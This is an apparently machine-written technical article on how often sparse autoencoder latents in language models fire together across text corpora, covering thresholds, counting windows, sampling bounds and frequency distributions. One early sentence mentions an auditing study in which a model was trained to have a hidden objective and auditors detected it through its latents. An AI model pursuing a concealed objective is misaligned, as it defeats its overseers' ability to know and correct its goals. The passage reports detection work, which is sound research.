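# How often sparse autoencoder latents fire together across large text corpora

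## What a latent is and what counts as firing together

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. These parts are called latents. An autoencoder has thousands to millions of them, and typically a few dozen are active on any given word. Two latents co-occur when both are active at the same place in a text. Researchers count how often each pair co-occurs over a large body of text to find which latents tend to appear together, and the results depend heavily on how they define "active" and "the same place".

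The counts matter because people hope to label each latent by looking at the texts on which it is active, and then to read the model's state off the labels. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, describe an exercise in which researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective, and one team of auditors quickly found it by inspecting latents that were active during suspicious behaviour. This method is harder to use if combinations of latents have meanings of their own, since a dictionary of a few thousand latents already has millions of pairs, and nobody can label them all. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, who counted co-occurrences in two language models, imagine a small dictionary with one latent for "red" and one for "circle" but none for "red circle". The dictionary then represents a red circle only by the two latents being active together, which anyone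 reading the latents one by one will miss.

### From the activation vector to a short list

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. This vector has 1,280 entries in GPT-2 large and 3,584 in Google's Gemma 2 9B, both of which Levinson (2026) used in *MetaSAEs*. Individual neurons in such models often respond to unrelated contexts. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) summarises the usual hypothesis for this, superposition, which is that the model represents more features than the layer has dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles to one another.

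For example, a plane can hold three feature directions at 120 degrees to each other. If only one feature is present, projecting the vector onto each direction gives a positive number for the right feature and negative numbers for the other two, so setting the negatives to zero recovers the feature's strength exactly. If two features are present at full strength, each of their projections drops to one half. Extra directions therefore cause little error as long as their features rarely occur together. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) make the same point about language models in *Gemma Scope*, where they say that superposition is useful for features that do not co-occur.

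Sparse autoencoders assume that the model builds its activation vector by adding up feature directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present, and that only a small subset of features is present at once. The autoencoder tries to undo the addition. Its encoder takes the vector x, with d entries, and computes a score for each of m latents. A non-linear function σ then sets most of the scores to zero:

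z = σ(Ex + b)

The result z is the sparse code, and its i-th entry is the activation of latent i on that token. The decoder rebuilds the vector from the code:

x̂ = Dz + c

Latent i adds column i of D to the reconstruction, scaled by the latent's activation. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the squared error between x̂ and x small while keeping most entries of z at zero.

If the model has more features than dimensions, the dictionary needs more latents than the vector has entries. The dictionaries in Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, range from about 16,000 to a million latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024).

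Lieberum and colleagues call a unit of the autoencoder a "latent" to distinguish it from a feature that the language model represents. Earlier papers use "feature" for both, but the two don't always match. Training rewards good reconstruction from few latents, and a latent can help with this without matching any underlying feature. In a toy example from *A is for Absorption* (2024), the latent for "starts with S" stays off on the word "short" because the latent for "short" already contributes the "starts with S" information.

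### How many latents are active

A token's L0 is the number of latents active on it. How L0 behaves depends on σ and the training penalty, which the person training the autoencoder chooses.

Gao and colleagues use TopK, a rule under which the encoder keeps the k largest scores on every token and zeroes the rest, so L0 is k for every token. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, consider the fixed number a weakness because some concepts need more dimensions than others. It also affects co-occurrence, because a token with little to represent still has k active latents, and the weakest of them count as much as the strongest in the pair counts.

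The older method uses the ReLU function, which zeroes only negative scores, and adds an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the activations, to the training loss. L0 then varies from token to token, so the published figure is an average. Because the penalty grows with the size of each activation, it pushes all of them toward zero, including the correct ones.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, avoid this with JumpReLU, the function that Gemma Scope uses. Each latent has its own learned threshold θ. A score above θ passes through unchanged and a score below it becomes zero. Training adds a fixed penalty λ for each active latent. Because the number of active latents does not change smoothly as a threshold moves, it provides no useful gradient for ordinary training, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate one from scores close to θ. Their formula implies that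 a threshold settles where a borderline activation reduces the squared error by about as much as it adds to the penalty. In such an autoencoder, a latent is active when it improves the reconstruction enough to offset its penalty, and its concept need not be present in the text.

A fourth rule, BatchTopK, applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so L0 averages k but individual tokens can have more or fewer active latents. This makes activity awkward to define, since a latent with the same score may count as active in one batch and not in another. Levinson uses this rule and calibrates a fixed threshold for each latent on 5 million tokens before counting.

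The resulting averages vary widely. Li and colleagues use an autoencoder with an average L0 of 41 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Clarke and colleagues report that existing dictionaries of about 16,000 latents for the same layer have averages from 22 to 445. They also find that the average in GPT-2 Small levels off near 30 as dictionaries grow.

### The activity matrix and the co-occurrence matrix

All the counts come from the binary activity matrix B, which has a row for each token of the corpus and a column for each latent. An entry is 1 if the latent is active on that token and 0 otherwise. The sum of a row is that token's L0, and the sum of a column divided by the number of tokens is that latent's activation frequency, p_i. Row sums and column sums count the same 1s, so the activation frequencies of all latents add up to the average L0. The autoencoder of Li and colleagues has an average L0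 of 41 and about 16,000 latents, so its mean activation frequency is about 0.25%.

Actual frequencies lie far above and below such a mean. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. At the other extreme, dead latents never activate. Because this can't be confirmed with a finite text, Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without an activation. They found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. When they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to model the remaining reconstruction error, only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent autoencoder were dead. They also cite an earlier dictionary of 34 million latents in which only 12 million were alive. Dead latents count toward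 the published dictionary size but can't fire together with any other latent, so about seven eighths of the nominal pairs in that dictionary could not occur.

The co-occurrence matrix is BᵀB, where B is the activity matrix. Its entry n_ij, the pair count, is the number of tokens on which latents i and j are both active. Each diagonal entry n_ii is the number of tokens on which latent i is active.

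A case small enough to do by hand is the five-token text "On Monday she left Paris", with four invented latents: A for days of the week, B for capitalised words, C for cities and D for travel. Suppose the encoder gives these activations:

| Token | A (days) | B (capitals) | C (cities) | D (travel) | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 0 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Monday | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| she | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
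| left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.2 | 1 |
| Paris | 0 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 3 |

With the threshold at zero, the activation frequencies are 1/5 for A, 3/5 for B, 1/5 for C and 3/5 for D. They sum to 1.6, which is also the average L0. "Monday" contributes one pair, A with B. "Paris" contributes three: B with C, B with D, and C with D. The other tokens have one active latent each and contribute none. The co-occurrence matrix is:

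| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Four of the six possible pairs occur, once each. The matrix no longer shows that B was weak on "Paris" and C was strong.

### Choices that change the counts

Zero is the natural threshold because the decoder adds something for every activation above it, but weak activations are often noise. Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that under plain ReLU, a latent's score is low but not always negative when its feature is absent, and any small positive score counts as an activation. Gao and colleagues offer some evidence from a comparison of TopK and ReLU autoencoders with the same dictionary size and similar L0. They used a program that describes each latent by short word patterns. The patterns caught over 1.5 times as large a share of the activations in the TopK autoencoders,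 with only slightly more false alarms, so they conclude that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations.

Some studies therefore use a higher threshold. Li and colleagues count a latent as active when its activation is above 1, and Clarke and colleagues use 1.5 for GPT-2 Small. In the toy text, a threshold of 1 removes the faint travel activation on "she" but doesn't change any of the four pairs. A threshold of 1.5 also removes B from "Paris", which eliminates two of the pairs. Lieberum and colleagues note that the raw size of activation vectors varies over several orders of magnitude between layers and sites of a model, so a threshold of 1 may be strict in one place and have almost no effect in another.

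The window over which latents are counted matters even more. Clarke and colleagues and Levinson count two latents as co-occurring when both are active on the same token. Li and colleagues divide text into blocks of 256 tokens and count a pair once for every block in which both latents are active. *Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which builds a search engine from latents, adds up each latent's activations over a whole query or document and counts every latent with a positive total as present in the text. If the toy sentence is a single window, all six pairs occur, including days with cities, which never share a token. Two latents active on the same token both add their directions to the same vector, whereas two latents active in the same passage may only reflect a text that mentions both subjects.

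Special tokens can dominate either kind. Many models put a beginning-of-text token before each document. Nothing precedes it, so its activation vector is always the same, and the same latents fire together on it once per document. With documents of 1,024 tokens, a pair active only on this token co-occurs on about 0.1% of all tokens, which is a lot when the mean latent is active on 0.25%. Clarke and colleagues had this problem in Gemma 2 2B. Their grouping method discards weak pairs until no group has more than 200 latents, and the pairs from the beginning-of-text token raised the cut-off very high. They then excluded beginning, end and padding tokens. Lieberum and colleagues had already excluded those tokens when training the autoencoders, so nothing in training had made the latents sparse on them.

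A latent's activation frequency also depends on the corpus. If a latent is active only on computer code, raising code's share of the corpus from 1% to 10% multiplies the latent's frequency by ten. Even frequencies within a single paper can come from different texts. Sun and colleagues took frequencies for Gemma Scope from the public website Neuronpedia and measured those of their own autoencoders on 100 million tokens of the web corpus C4. Li and colleagues used 50,000 documents from The Pile, a mixed collection that includes code and mathematics.

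The amount of text matters as well as its kind, because most latents fire rarely and most pairs fire together much less often. For GPT-2 large, Levinson counted pairs over 35 million tokens. For Gemma 2 9B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100, the comparison of training settings used only 5 million. If latents fired independently, two of average frequency would fire together on about a dozen tokens in a sample that size, and two that were each ten times rarer would most likely never fire together. Levinson calls this scan underpowered and treats the Gemma results as only directional.

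## From the pairs on one token to the pairs in a corpus

In the toy sentence above, three latents were active on "Paris", so that token contributed three pairs. With a real autoencoder, a token typically contributes hundreds of pairs, while the dictionary has many millions of possible pairs. The length of a corpus therefore limits how many of them it can contain. We can also calculate how many to expect if latents fired independently, which helps us interpret a pair's absence.

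### Pairs on one token

If k latents are active on a token, each can pair with the k − 1 others. This counts every pair twice, so the token has k(k − 1)/2 pairs. By the same reasoning, a dictionary of m latents has m(m − 1)/2 possible pairs. The autoencoder that Li and colleagues used on Gemma 2 2B has an average L0 of 41 and a dictionary of 16,384 latents. A token with exactly 41 active latents has 820 of the dictionary's 134,209,536 possible pairs, or about one in 164,000.

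Both numbers grow roughly with the square of L0, so doubling L0 gives about four times as many pairs per token. Depending on the choice of autoencoder, the averages already given for this layer range from 22 to 445, which correspond to 231 and 98,790 pairs per token.

The figure of 820 is exact only if every token has 41 active latents. If K is the L0 of a randomly chosen token, the average number of pairs per token is

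(E[K²] − E[K]) / 2

where E stands for the average over tokens. Since E[K²] equals the square of the average plus the variance, this is the same as putting the average L0 into k(k − 1)/2 and adding half the variance. With an average of 41 and a standard deviation of 20, for example, the average token has 1,020 pairs. In an extreme case, half the tokens have one active latent and half have 81. The average L0 is still 41, but the average number of pairs is 1,620, and all of them come from half of the text.

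L0 does vary this much. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) plots the number of active latents per token for a BatchTopK autoencoder, which ranges from one to more than 80. The tokens at the low end are mainly beginning-of-text tokens, which carry little information. A token with 80 active latents has 3,160 pairs and a token with one has none, so tokens with many active latents contribute a disproportionate share of any co-occurrence matrix. A published average L0 gives only a lower limit on the average number of pairs per token.

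### The most pairs a corpus can contain

A corpus of T tokens with k active latents on each gives T·k(k − 1)/2 sightings of pairs. The number of distinct pairs can't be larger than this, and it can't be larger than the number of pairs in the dictionary. The upper bound is therefore the smaller of

T·k(k − 1)/2 and m(m − 1)/2.

In the example, the two numbers are equal at about 164,000 tokens, or 160 documents of 1,024 tokens each. In a longer corpus, counting alone can't rule out that every pair has occurred.

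A corpus could reach the bound only if no pair occurred twice, and real text is far from this because common words and constructions keep activating the same latents together. A similar bound applies to each latent. A latent that is active on n tokens can fire with at most 40n others, so it must be active on at least 410 tokens to fire with all 16,383. If it fires once in 100,000 tokens, that takes about 41 million tokens of text.

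The crossover point is roughly (m/k)² tokens, so it rises quickly with dictionary size. With a million latents and the same L0 of 41, it would be about 610 million tokens. Clarke and colleagues sampled 2.048 million tokens for dictionaries of up to 49,152 latents on GPT-2 Small, where about 30 latents were active per token. If exactly 30 were active on every token, each token would have 435 pairs, and the sample could contain at most 74% of the 1.2 billion possible pairs in the largest dictionary, so at least a quarter would be missing regardless of what the latents represented.

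The 74% figure holds only if L0 is constant, which it is not for the ReLU autoencoders in this study. If L0 had the same average but a standard deviation of 18, the sample would contain enough sightings to cover every pair once. The 74% therefore indicates the scale of the problem but is not a firm limit for this sample.

The table compares this sample with the two scans by Levinson. The latent counts, L0 values and token counts come from the studies, and the other values are calculated assuming a constant L0. The last column shows how many times a pair would occur if both latents had the average activation frequency and fired independently.

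| Scan | Latents | L0 | Pairs per token | Pairs in dictionary | Tokens at which the bound reaches every pair | Tokens scanned | Expected count of an average pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, GPT-2 Small | 49,152 | about 30 | 435 | 1.2 billion | 2.8 million | 2.048 million | 0.76 |
| Levinson, GPT-2 large | 20,480 | 64 | 2,016 | 210 million | 104,000 | 35 million | 342 |
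| Levinson, Gemma 2 9B | 65,536 | 100 | 4,950 | 2.1 billion | 434,000 | 5 million | 12 |

The GPT-2 large scan is over 300 times longer than the bound requires. Even the Gemma 2 9B scan, which Levinson considers underpowered, is more than 11 times longer.

### How many distinct pairs to expect

The bound is a best case. For a more realistic figure, suppose that latents fire independently of one another and that tokens are independent too. Latents i and j are then both active on a given token with probability p_i p_j, and they are absent as a pair from all T tokens with probability (1 − p_i p_j)^T. The expected number of distinct pairs is the sum, over all pairs, of

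1 − (1 − p_i p_j)^T

If every latent in the example dictionary has the mean activation frequency of 0.25%, each pair occurs on about 6.3 tokens in a million. By the formula, about 47% of all pairs, or 62 million, have occurred at least once after 100,000 tokens. This is below the upper bound of 61% for that length, mostly because some pairs occur more than once.

| Tokens | Upper bound, with 41 latents active on every token | Expected share, with independent latents of equal frequency |
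|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6% | 6% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 47% |
| 164,000 | 100% | 64% |
| 500,000 | 100% | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 99.8% |

At first almost every sighting is a new pair, so the two columns agree. Later, most sightings are repeats, and the last few pairs take a long time to appear. After a million tokens, about 256,000 pairs would still be missing, and the expected number of missing pairs would fall to one only after about 3 million tokens.

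Training with a penalty on each active latent favours something close to this idealised case. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that the JumpReLU objective is equivalent to a prior in which the number of active latents is drawn independently for each token and every set of that size is equally likely. But the latents are also trained to reconstruct real activation vectors, which don't follow this prior.

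Departures from the idealised case lower the number of distinct pairs. For independently drawn tokens, the expected number is largest when all pairs have the same rate, because the probability that a pair appears at least once rises with its rate, but by less with each further increase. If some pairs become more common and others rarer while the average number of pairs per token stays the same, this probability rises less for the common pairs than it falls for the rare ones. This holds whether the rates differ because some latents fire more often than others or because certain latents tend to fire together.

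For the sample of Clarke and colleagues, the same formula gives 53% of pairs occurring at least once if the 49,152 latents fire equally often and independently. Nearly half of all pairs would then be missing by chance. Clarke and colleagues report that many latents co-occur much more rarely than their activation frequencies would predict, but in a dictionary this large, the sample size could explain part of that result. An average pair is expected to occur 0.76 times by chance, so it falls below chance if it never occurs and above chance if it occurs even once.

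### Triples

Three latents that fire together may mean something that no two of them do. Triples are far harder to sample than pairs, however. A token with k active latents has k(k − 1)(k − 2)/6 triples. With 41 active latents this is 10,660, out of about 7.3 × 10¹¹ triples in the dictionary of 16,384. If no triple repeated, it would take about 69 million tokens to cover them all, 420 times as many as for pairs. Covering every group of four would take about 30 billion tokens under the same assumption.

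If latents were independent and equally frequent, 100,000 tokens would contain 47% of the possible pairs but only 0.16% of the possible triples. Even 35 million tokens, the length of Levinson's larger scan, would contain about 42% of the triples in this smaller dictionary. At four bytes per count, a full table of pairs takes about half a gigabyte and a full table of triples takes nearly three terabytes, so a practical program has to store only the triples that occur or restrict the search to some of the latents.

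Variation in L0 also affects triples more than pairs. In the extreme case above, where half the tokens have one active latent and half have 81, the average number of pairs is about double what it would be if every token had 41, and the average number of triples is four times what it would be.

Pair counts can't substitute for triple counts. If latents A and B fire together on one token, B and C on another, and A and C on a third, each pair has a count of one and the triple has a count of zero. Each pair would also have a count of one if all three latents fired together on a single token.

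### Published counts

Studies of co-occurrence usually report how strongly pairs are associated but not how many pairs never occurred. The closest published measurement covers pairs of latents in neighbouring layers, each with its own dictionary. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) studied how the latents of GPT-2 Small change from one layer to the next. They ran samples of The Pile through the model and counted how often both latents of a pair were active. Each layer's autoencoder had 24,576 latents, so two neighbouring layers have about 604 million pairs with one latent from each layer.

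Between layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of pairs fired together ten or fewer times in 2 million tokens. In 10 million tokens, the share was 86%. Balcells and colleagues classed these pairs as "never" firing together, to exclude correlations that rest on a handful of tokens. The share of pairs that did not fire together even once in 10 million tokens is therefore lower than 86%, by an unknown amount.

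This definition makes the result very sensitive to the length of the sample. Suppose that about 30 latents per layer were active on each token, and that all latents fired independently and equally often. The average pair would occur 3 times in 2 million tokens and 15 times in 10 million, so nearly all pairs would count as "never" in the shorter sample and about 12% in the longer one. The published 86% is much higher, which unequal frequencies or a stricter activation threshold could explain. For their other measures, Balcells and colleagues counted a latent as active only above 20% of its maximum activation, which leaves fewer active latents per token than a threshold of zero.

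They also compared correlations from 10 million tokens with those from 100 million and found little change. The correlations differed by 0.00019 on average, and the undefined entries in the two matrices overlapped by 97.7%. They interpret an undefined entry as a pair that never fired together. But under the usual formula, a correlation is undefined only if one of the latents has the same activation on every token, as when it never fires. Two latents that fire only on different tokens have a slightly negative correlation. Unless their program handled such pairs specially, the overlap mostly shows that the same latents never fired in either sample. The small average difference is also weak evidence of stability, since most of the correlations are close to zero.

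A published figure from Levinson's GPT-2 large scan gives a lower limit on how many distinct pairs within a single dictionary fire together at least once. About 75.7% of the 210 million pairs had a negative phi coefficient, meaning they fired together less often than expected by chance. A pair that never fires together is always below chance if both of its latents are active somewhere in the text. The remaining 24.3%, or about 51 million pairs, must therefore have fired together at least once, apart from a negligible number involving dead latents. A token of average L0 has 2,016 pairs.

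The true number is probably higher, since a pair can occur many times and still be below chance. If all latents fired equally often, an average pair would occur about 340 times in this scan, and a pair that occurred 200 times would have a negative coefficient. So 75.7% is an upper limit on the share of pairs that never occurred.

### What an unseen pair proves

Two latents that never fire together in a sample may still have a true rate of firing together above zero. If that rate is r per token, the probability that they never fire together in T independent tokens is (1 − r)^T, which falls below 5% once r is above about 3/T. So if a pair never fires together in T tokens, its rate is at most about 3/T, with 95% confidence.

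For 35 million tokens, the limit is about one token in 12 million. The pair could still occur up to 86 times in a billion tokens of similar text.

Whether this limit is informative depends on how often the two latents would fire together by chance. In the example dictionary, an average pair would do so on 6.3 tokens in a million. If a pair never fires together in 100,000 tokens, its rate could still be as high as 30 in a million, so the zero count doesn't suggest that the latents avoid each other. A count of zero puts the rate below chance only after about 480,000 tokens, or 48 million if each latent is ten times rarer than average.

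These limits apply only to a pair chosen in advance. A search of the whole dictionary for unseen pairs will find many that are missing by chance. After 480,000 tokens, 5% of all pairs, or 6.7 million, would be unseen even if all latents were independent and equally frequent. A list of unseen pairs from a sample of this length would therefore include many whose latents fire together no less often than chance predicts.

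The calculation also assumes that tokens are independent, but tokens from the same document are not. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) measured how long the signal along a latent's direction lasts after the latent fires, using Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B on text from The Pile. The signal faded more slowly in natural documents than in a control made of sentences from different documents. Earlier activations also helped reconstruct later activation vectors, but only when they came from the same document.

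In the first test, Luo and colleagues measured the model's activation vector, and a signal that lingers there may be too weak to activate the latent again. Still, their result suggests that a topic that makes two latents fire together once will often do so again a few sentences later. A pair might then be absent from most documents but occur ten times in each document that contains it.

Such bursts make a count of zero weaker evidence that a pair rarely fires together. Levinson used contexts of 128 tokens, so 35 million tokens make about 273,000 contexts. If the contexts are independent, a pair that appears in none of them could still appear in about one context in 91,000. If the pair fires on n tokens in each context where it appears, its rate per token could be as high as 3n/T, or n times the limit for independent tokens. Even this limit may be too low, since a long document can supply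 several contexts. Luo and colleagues found that persistence varies widely between latents, so no single correction works for all pairs. Taking one token from each of many documents avoids most of the problem but requires far more documents.

All these limits hold only for text like the sample. If two latents fire together only in computer code, the upper limit on their rate rises in proportion to code's share of the corpus. If the sample contains no code, its count of zero gives no information about code. A single prompt, such as a request for tax advice in the form of a sonnet, can also combine subjects that rarely appear together in ordinary text, and may activate pairs that no earlier document did.

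An autoencoder's weights seldom prevent two latents from firing together. In a ReLU or JumpReLU autoencoder, a latent is active when the activation vector lies far enough in the direction of its encoder weights. Unless two latents have exactly opposite encoder directions, some vector lies far enough along both to activate both. Whether the language model ever produces such a vector depends on its input text and has to be measured.

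## Uneven activation frequencies and where co-occurrences concentrate

Most of the calculations so far assumed that all latents fire equally often, but in real autoencoders their frequencies vary widely. Some latents are active on more than 30% of tokens, while the average in the example dictionary is 0.25%. Frequent latents belong to most of the pairs on any token, so a small part of the dictionary produces most of the counts in a co-occurrence matrix, though these pairs aren't necessarily the most worth examining.

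### How unequal the frequencies are

A latent's firing frequency is often roughly proportional to 1/rank, where rank 1 is the most frequent latent, so the hundredth latent fires about a tenth as often as the tenth. Word frequencies in natural language follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law. Zipf's law is the α = 1 case of a power law, in which frequency is proportional to 1/rank^α. A power law is a straight line with slope −α on a log-log plot, so researchers can estimate α by fitting a line.

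Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a straight line to log frequency against log rank for three TopK autoencoders that they trained on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. The dictionaries had about 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 latents, with 64, 128 and 256 active per token. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, the power-law exponents ranged from 1.00 to 1.20, and R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, ranged from 0.868 to 0.887. These R² values are limited evidence for a power law, because sorting guarantees that frequency falls with rank, and a straight line captures much of any steady decline.

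The line fitted the middle of the range, but the rarest latents fired much less often than it predicted. The short sample doesn't explain this, because with an exponent of 1, even the rarest latent of the largest dictionary would fire about 33 times in 100,000 tokens.

A pure power law also fails for the most frequent latents, since no latent can be active on more than 100% of tokens. In the example dictionary, with 16,384 latents and an average L0 of 41, frequencies proportional to 1/rank would require the top latent to be active on 399% of tokens. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, uses a version of Zipf's law that flattens the top of the curve by adding a constant β to the rank i:

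p_i ∝ 1/(i + β)^α

For the published autoencoders of Gao and colleagues, this curve had an R² of 0.982, or 0.996 for the latents ranked from 100 to 20,000. With activation vectors of GPT-2 Small's size, α was about 1.0 and β about 6.8. Beyond rank 20,000, the latents again fired less often than the curve predicted. Ayonrinde suggests that training causes this shortfall, because a latent that rarely fires receives few updates, becomes less useful and fires even less until it dies. The fit is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that these latents respond to things that are rare in text.

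If the same curve held for the example dictionary, the top latent would be active on 68% of tokens, and 46 latents would be dense. The median latent would be active on about 0.065% of tokens, a quarter of the mean.

Two studies report similar distributions in other kinds of models. Clavié and colleagues trained autoencoders on text retrievers, which turn queries and documents into vectors to match them. They call the latents' frequencies "approximately Zipfian", but they base this on a plot of one retriever, Nomic, on the search collection MS MARCO, and report no fitted curve. A group of latents has very high frequencies, and the frequencies of the rest fall less steeply than those of words.

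*Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) fits a power law to the activation frequencies of an autoencoder trained on an image model. Across seven image collections, R² was between 0.917 and 0.973 and the exponent between 1.20 and 2.32. Between 0.25% and 1.83% of the latents that ever fired were active in more than half of the images. The study counts a latent at most once per image, so these frequencies aren't comparable with frequencies per token.

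### Dense latents and opposite directions

Sun and colleagues studied the latents that activate most often, called dense latents, in Gemma 2 2B. In the Gemma Scope autoencoder for the model's last layer, they found 21 dense latents that raise or lower the probability of next tokens starting with a particular letter. These made up 20% of the dense latents, so there must have been about 105 in total, or 0.6% of the dictionary. The share of dense latents is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers.

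To test whether dense latents are an artefact of training, Sun and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder on the last layer and found the space spanned by its dense latents. They then removed that space from the activation vectors, and a new autoencoder trained on what remained had almost no dense latents. Many dense latents still appeared when they instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. The high frequencies therefore seem to come from the language model's activation vectors. But Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some dense latents may be noisy mixtures of several sparse features.

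Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues compared each latent with every other, multiplied the cosine similarity of their encoder directions by that of their decoder directions, and kept each latent's largest product. A product near 1 means the two latents are nearly opposite or nearly identical in both encoder and decoder directions, but they found no nearly identical pairs. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in TopK autoencoders and in GPT-2 Small.

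An autoencoder may need such pairs because its latents' activations can't be negative. If the model's activation vector varies in both directions along a line, one latent can represent only one side of it.

Two such latents should rarely fire together, since a vector that lies far along one direction lies far from the other. Sun and colleagues don't report pair counts, but in their examples, one latent of a pair often stops firing and the other starts when the topic changes. If each is active on 30% of tokens, independent firing would make them co-occur 9,000 times in 100,000 tokens, while the true count may be close to zero. This would be one of the largest shortfalls in the co-occurrence matrix but would only reflect how the autoencoder represents a single line.

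### An example with two groups of latents

A simplified dictionary shows how strongly co-occurrences concentrate in dense latents. Suppose that 164 of the 16,384 latents, or 1%, are each active on 10% of tokens. On average, they account for 16.4 of the 41 latents active on a token. The other 16,220 latents account for the remaining 24.6, so if they are all equally frequent, each is active on about 0.15% of tokens.

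If all latents fire independently, the expected number of pairs of a given kind on a token is the number of such pairs in the dictionary times the frequencies of their two latents:

| Kind of pair | Pairs in dictionary | Share of dictionary's pairs | Pairs per token | Share of sightings | Expected count of each pair in 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both dense | 13,366 | 0.01% | 134 | 16% | 1,000 |
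| One dense | 2,660,080 | 2.0% | 403 | 48% | 15 |
| Neither dense | 131,536,090 | 98.0% | 303 | 36% | 0.23 |

Pairs with at least one dense latent make up 2% of the dictionary's pairs but 64% of all co-occurrences. On average, 840 pairs fire together per token, slightly more than the 820 expected if L0 were always 41, because L0 varies when latents fire independently.

Unequal frequencies also reduce the number of distinct pairs that fire together. The formula for the expected number of distinct pairs implies that about 22% of pairs occur at least once in 100,000 tokens, compared with 47% when all latents fire equally often. After a million tokens, the shares are 90% with unequal frequencies and 99.8% with equal ones. The missing pairs are almost all between non-dense latents. Of the 2.7 million pairs with one dense latent, the expected number missing after 100,000 tokens is less than one.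 A list of every pair that ever fires together would therefore connect each dense latent to almost every other latent in the dictionary, because it fires so often.

Ayonrinde's curve gives totals similar to the example's, although real frequencies don't fall into two equal groups. For the same dictionary, it assigns 41% of all activity to the 164 most active latents, compared with 40% in the example. Pairs that include at least one of these latents make up 65% of co-occurrences. However, only about 14% of all pairs would occur in 100,000 tokens, because the remaining latents also have unequal frequencies. The share of pairs that occur could be even lower, since the rarest real latents fire less often than the curve predicts.

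Pairs of latents with opposite directions hardly affect these totals. If the 164 dense latents formed 82 such pairs that never fired together, the average token would lose only 0.8 of its 134 dense pairs.

### Measured pair counts across an MLP layer

Real pair counts are even more uneven than in the example. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) give summary statistics for three Pythia models in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. For each MLP layer, which transforms each token's vector separately, they trained one autoencoder on the vectors entering the layer and another on the vectors leaving it. Each pair combines a latent from the first autoencoder with one from the second, rather than two latents from the same dictionary.

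The Jacobian in the title is a table, computed for each token, of how much each output latent would change if each input latent changed slightly. Training penalises large entries so that each output latent depends on few input latents. An entry can be non-zero only if both latents are active, and each autoencoder keeps 32 latents per token, so at most 1,024 entries per token are non-zero. For each pair of latents, Farnik and colleagues counted the tokens with a non-zero entry. They note that nothing in their method makes an entry exactly zero when both latents are active, so their counts should nearly equal the number of tokens on which both latents fire.

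The sample was the first 10,000 records of the English part of C4. Each record is the text of a web page, so the sample contains far more than 10,000 tokens. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published statistics.

| Model and layer | Latents in each autoencoder | Median count | Mean count | Standard deviation | Sightings from the rarer half of pairs | Average count, weighted by sightings |
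|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, layer 3 | 32,768 | 3 | 179 | 5,850 | at most 0.8% | 191,000 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 7 | 49,152 | 2 | 63 | 2,290 | at most 1.6% | 83,000 |
| Pythia-410m, layer 15 | 65,536 | 6 | 119 | 2,150 | at most 2.5% | 39,000 |

In Pythia-70m, the rarer half of the pairs have counts of 3 or less. They contribute at most 1.5 to the mean of 179, or at most about 0.8% of all sightings. The last column gives the average count, across the whole sample, of the pair behind a randomly chosen sighting. This equals the mean count plus the variance divided by the mean. In Pythia-70m, a random sighting is far more likely to come from a pair that occurs tens or hundreds of thousands of times than from a typical pair, which occurs 3 times.

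The statistics must leave out pairs of latents that never co-occurred. Pythia-70m has 1.07 billion possible pairs of input and output latents. If the statistics included every pair, a mean of 179 co-occurrences per pair would require about 188 million tokens, or nearly 19,000 per web page, which is implausibly many.

The same arithmetic gives an estimate of how many distinct pairs occurred. If the average page has 450 tokens, the sample has 4.5 million tokens and about 4.6 billion sightings. Dividing the sightings by the mean count per pair gives 26 million distinct pairs, or 2.4% of those possible in Pythia-70m. The same calculation gives 3.0% for Pythia-160m and 0.9% for Pythia-410m. If latents were independent and equally frequent, nearly 99% of the possible pairs in Pythia-70m would have occurred. The three lower percentages are rough because they are proportional to the assumed page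 length, but no realistic length would eliminate the difference.

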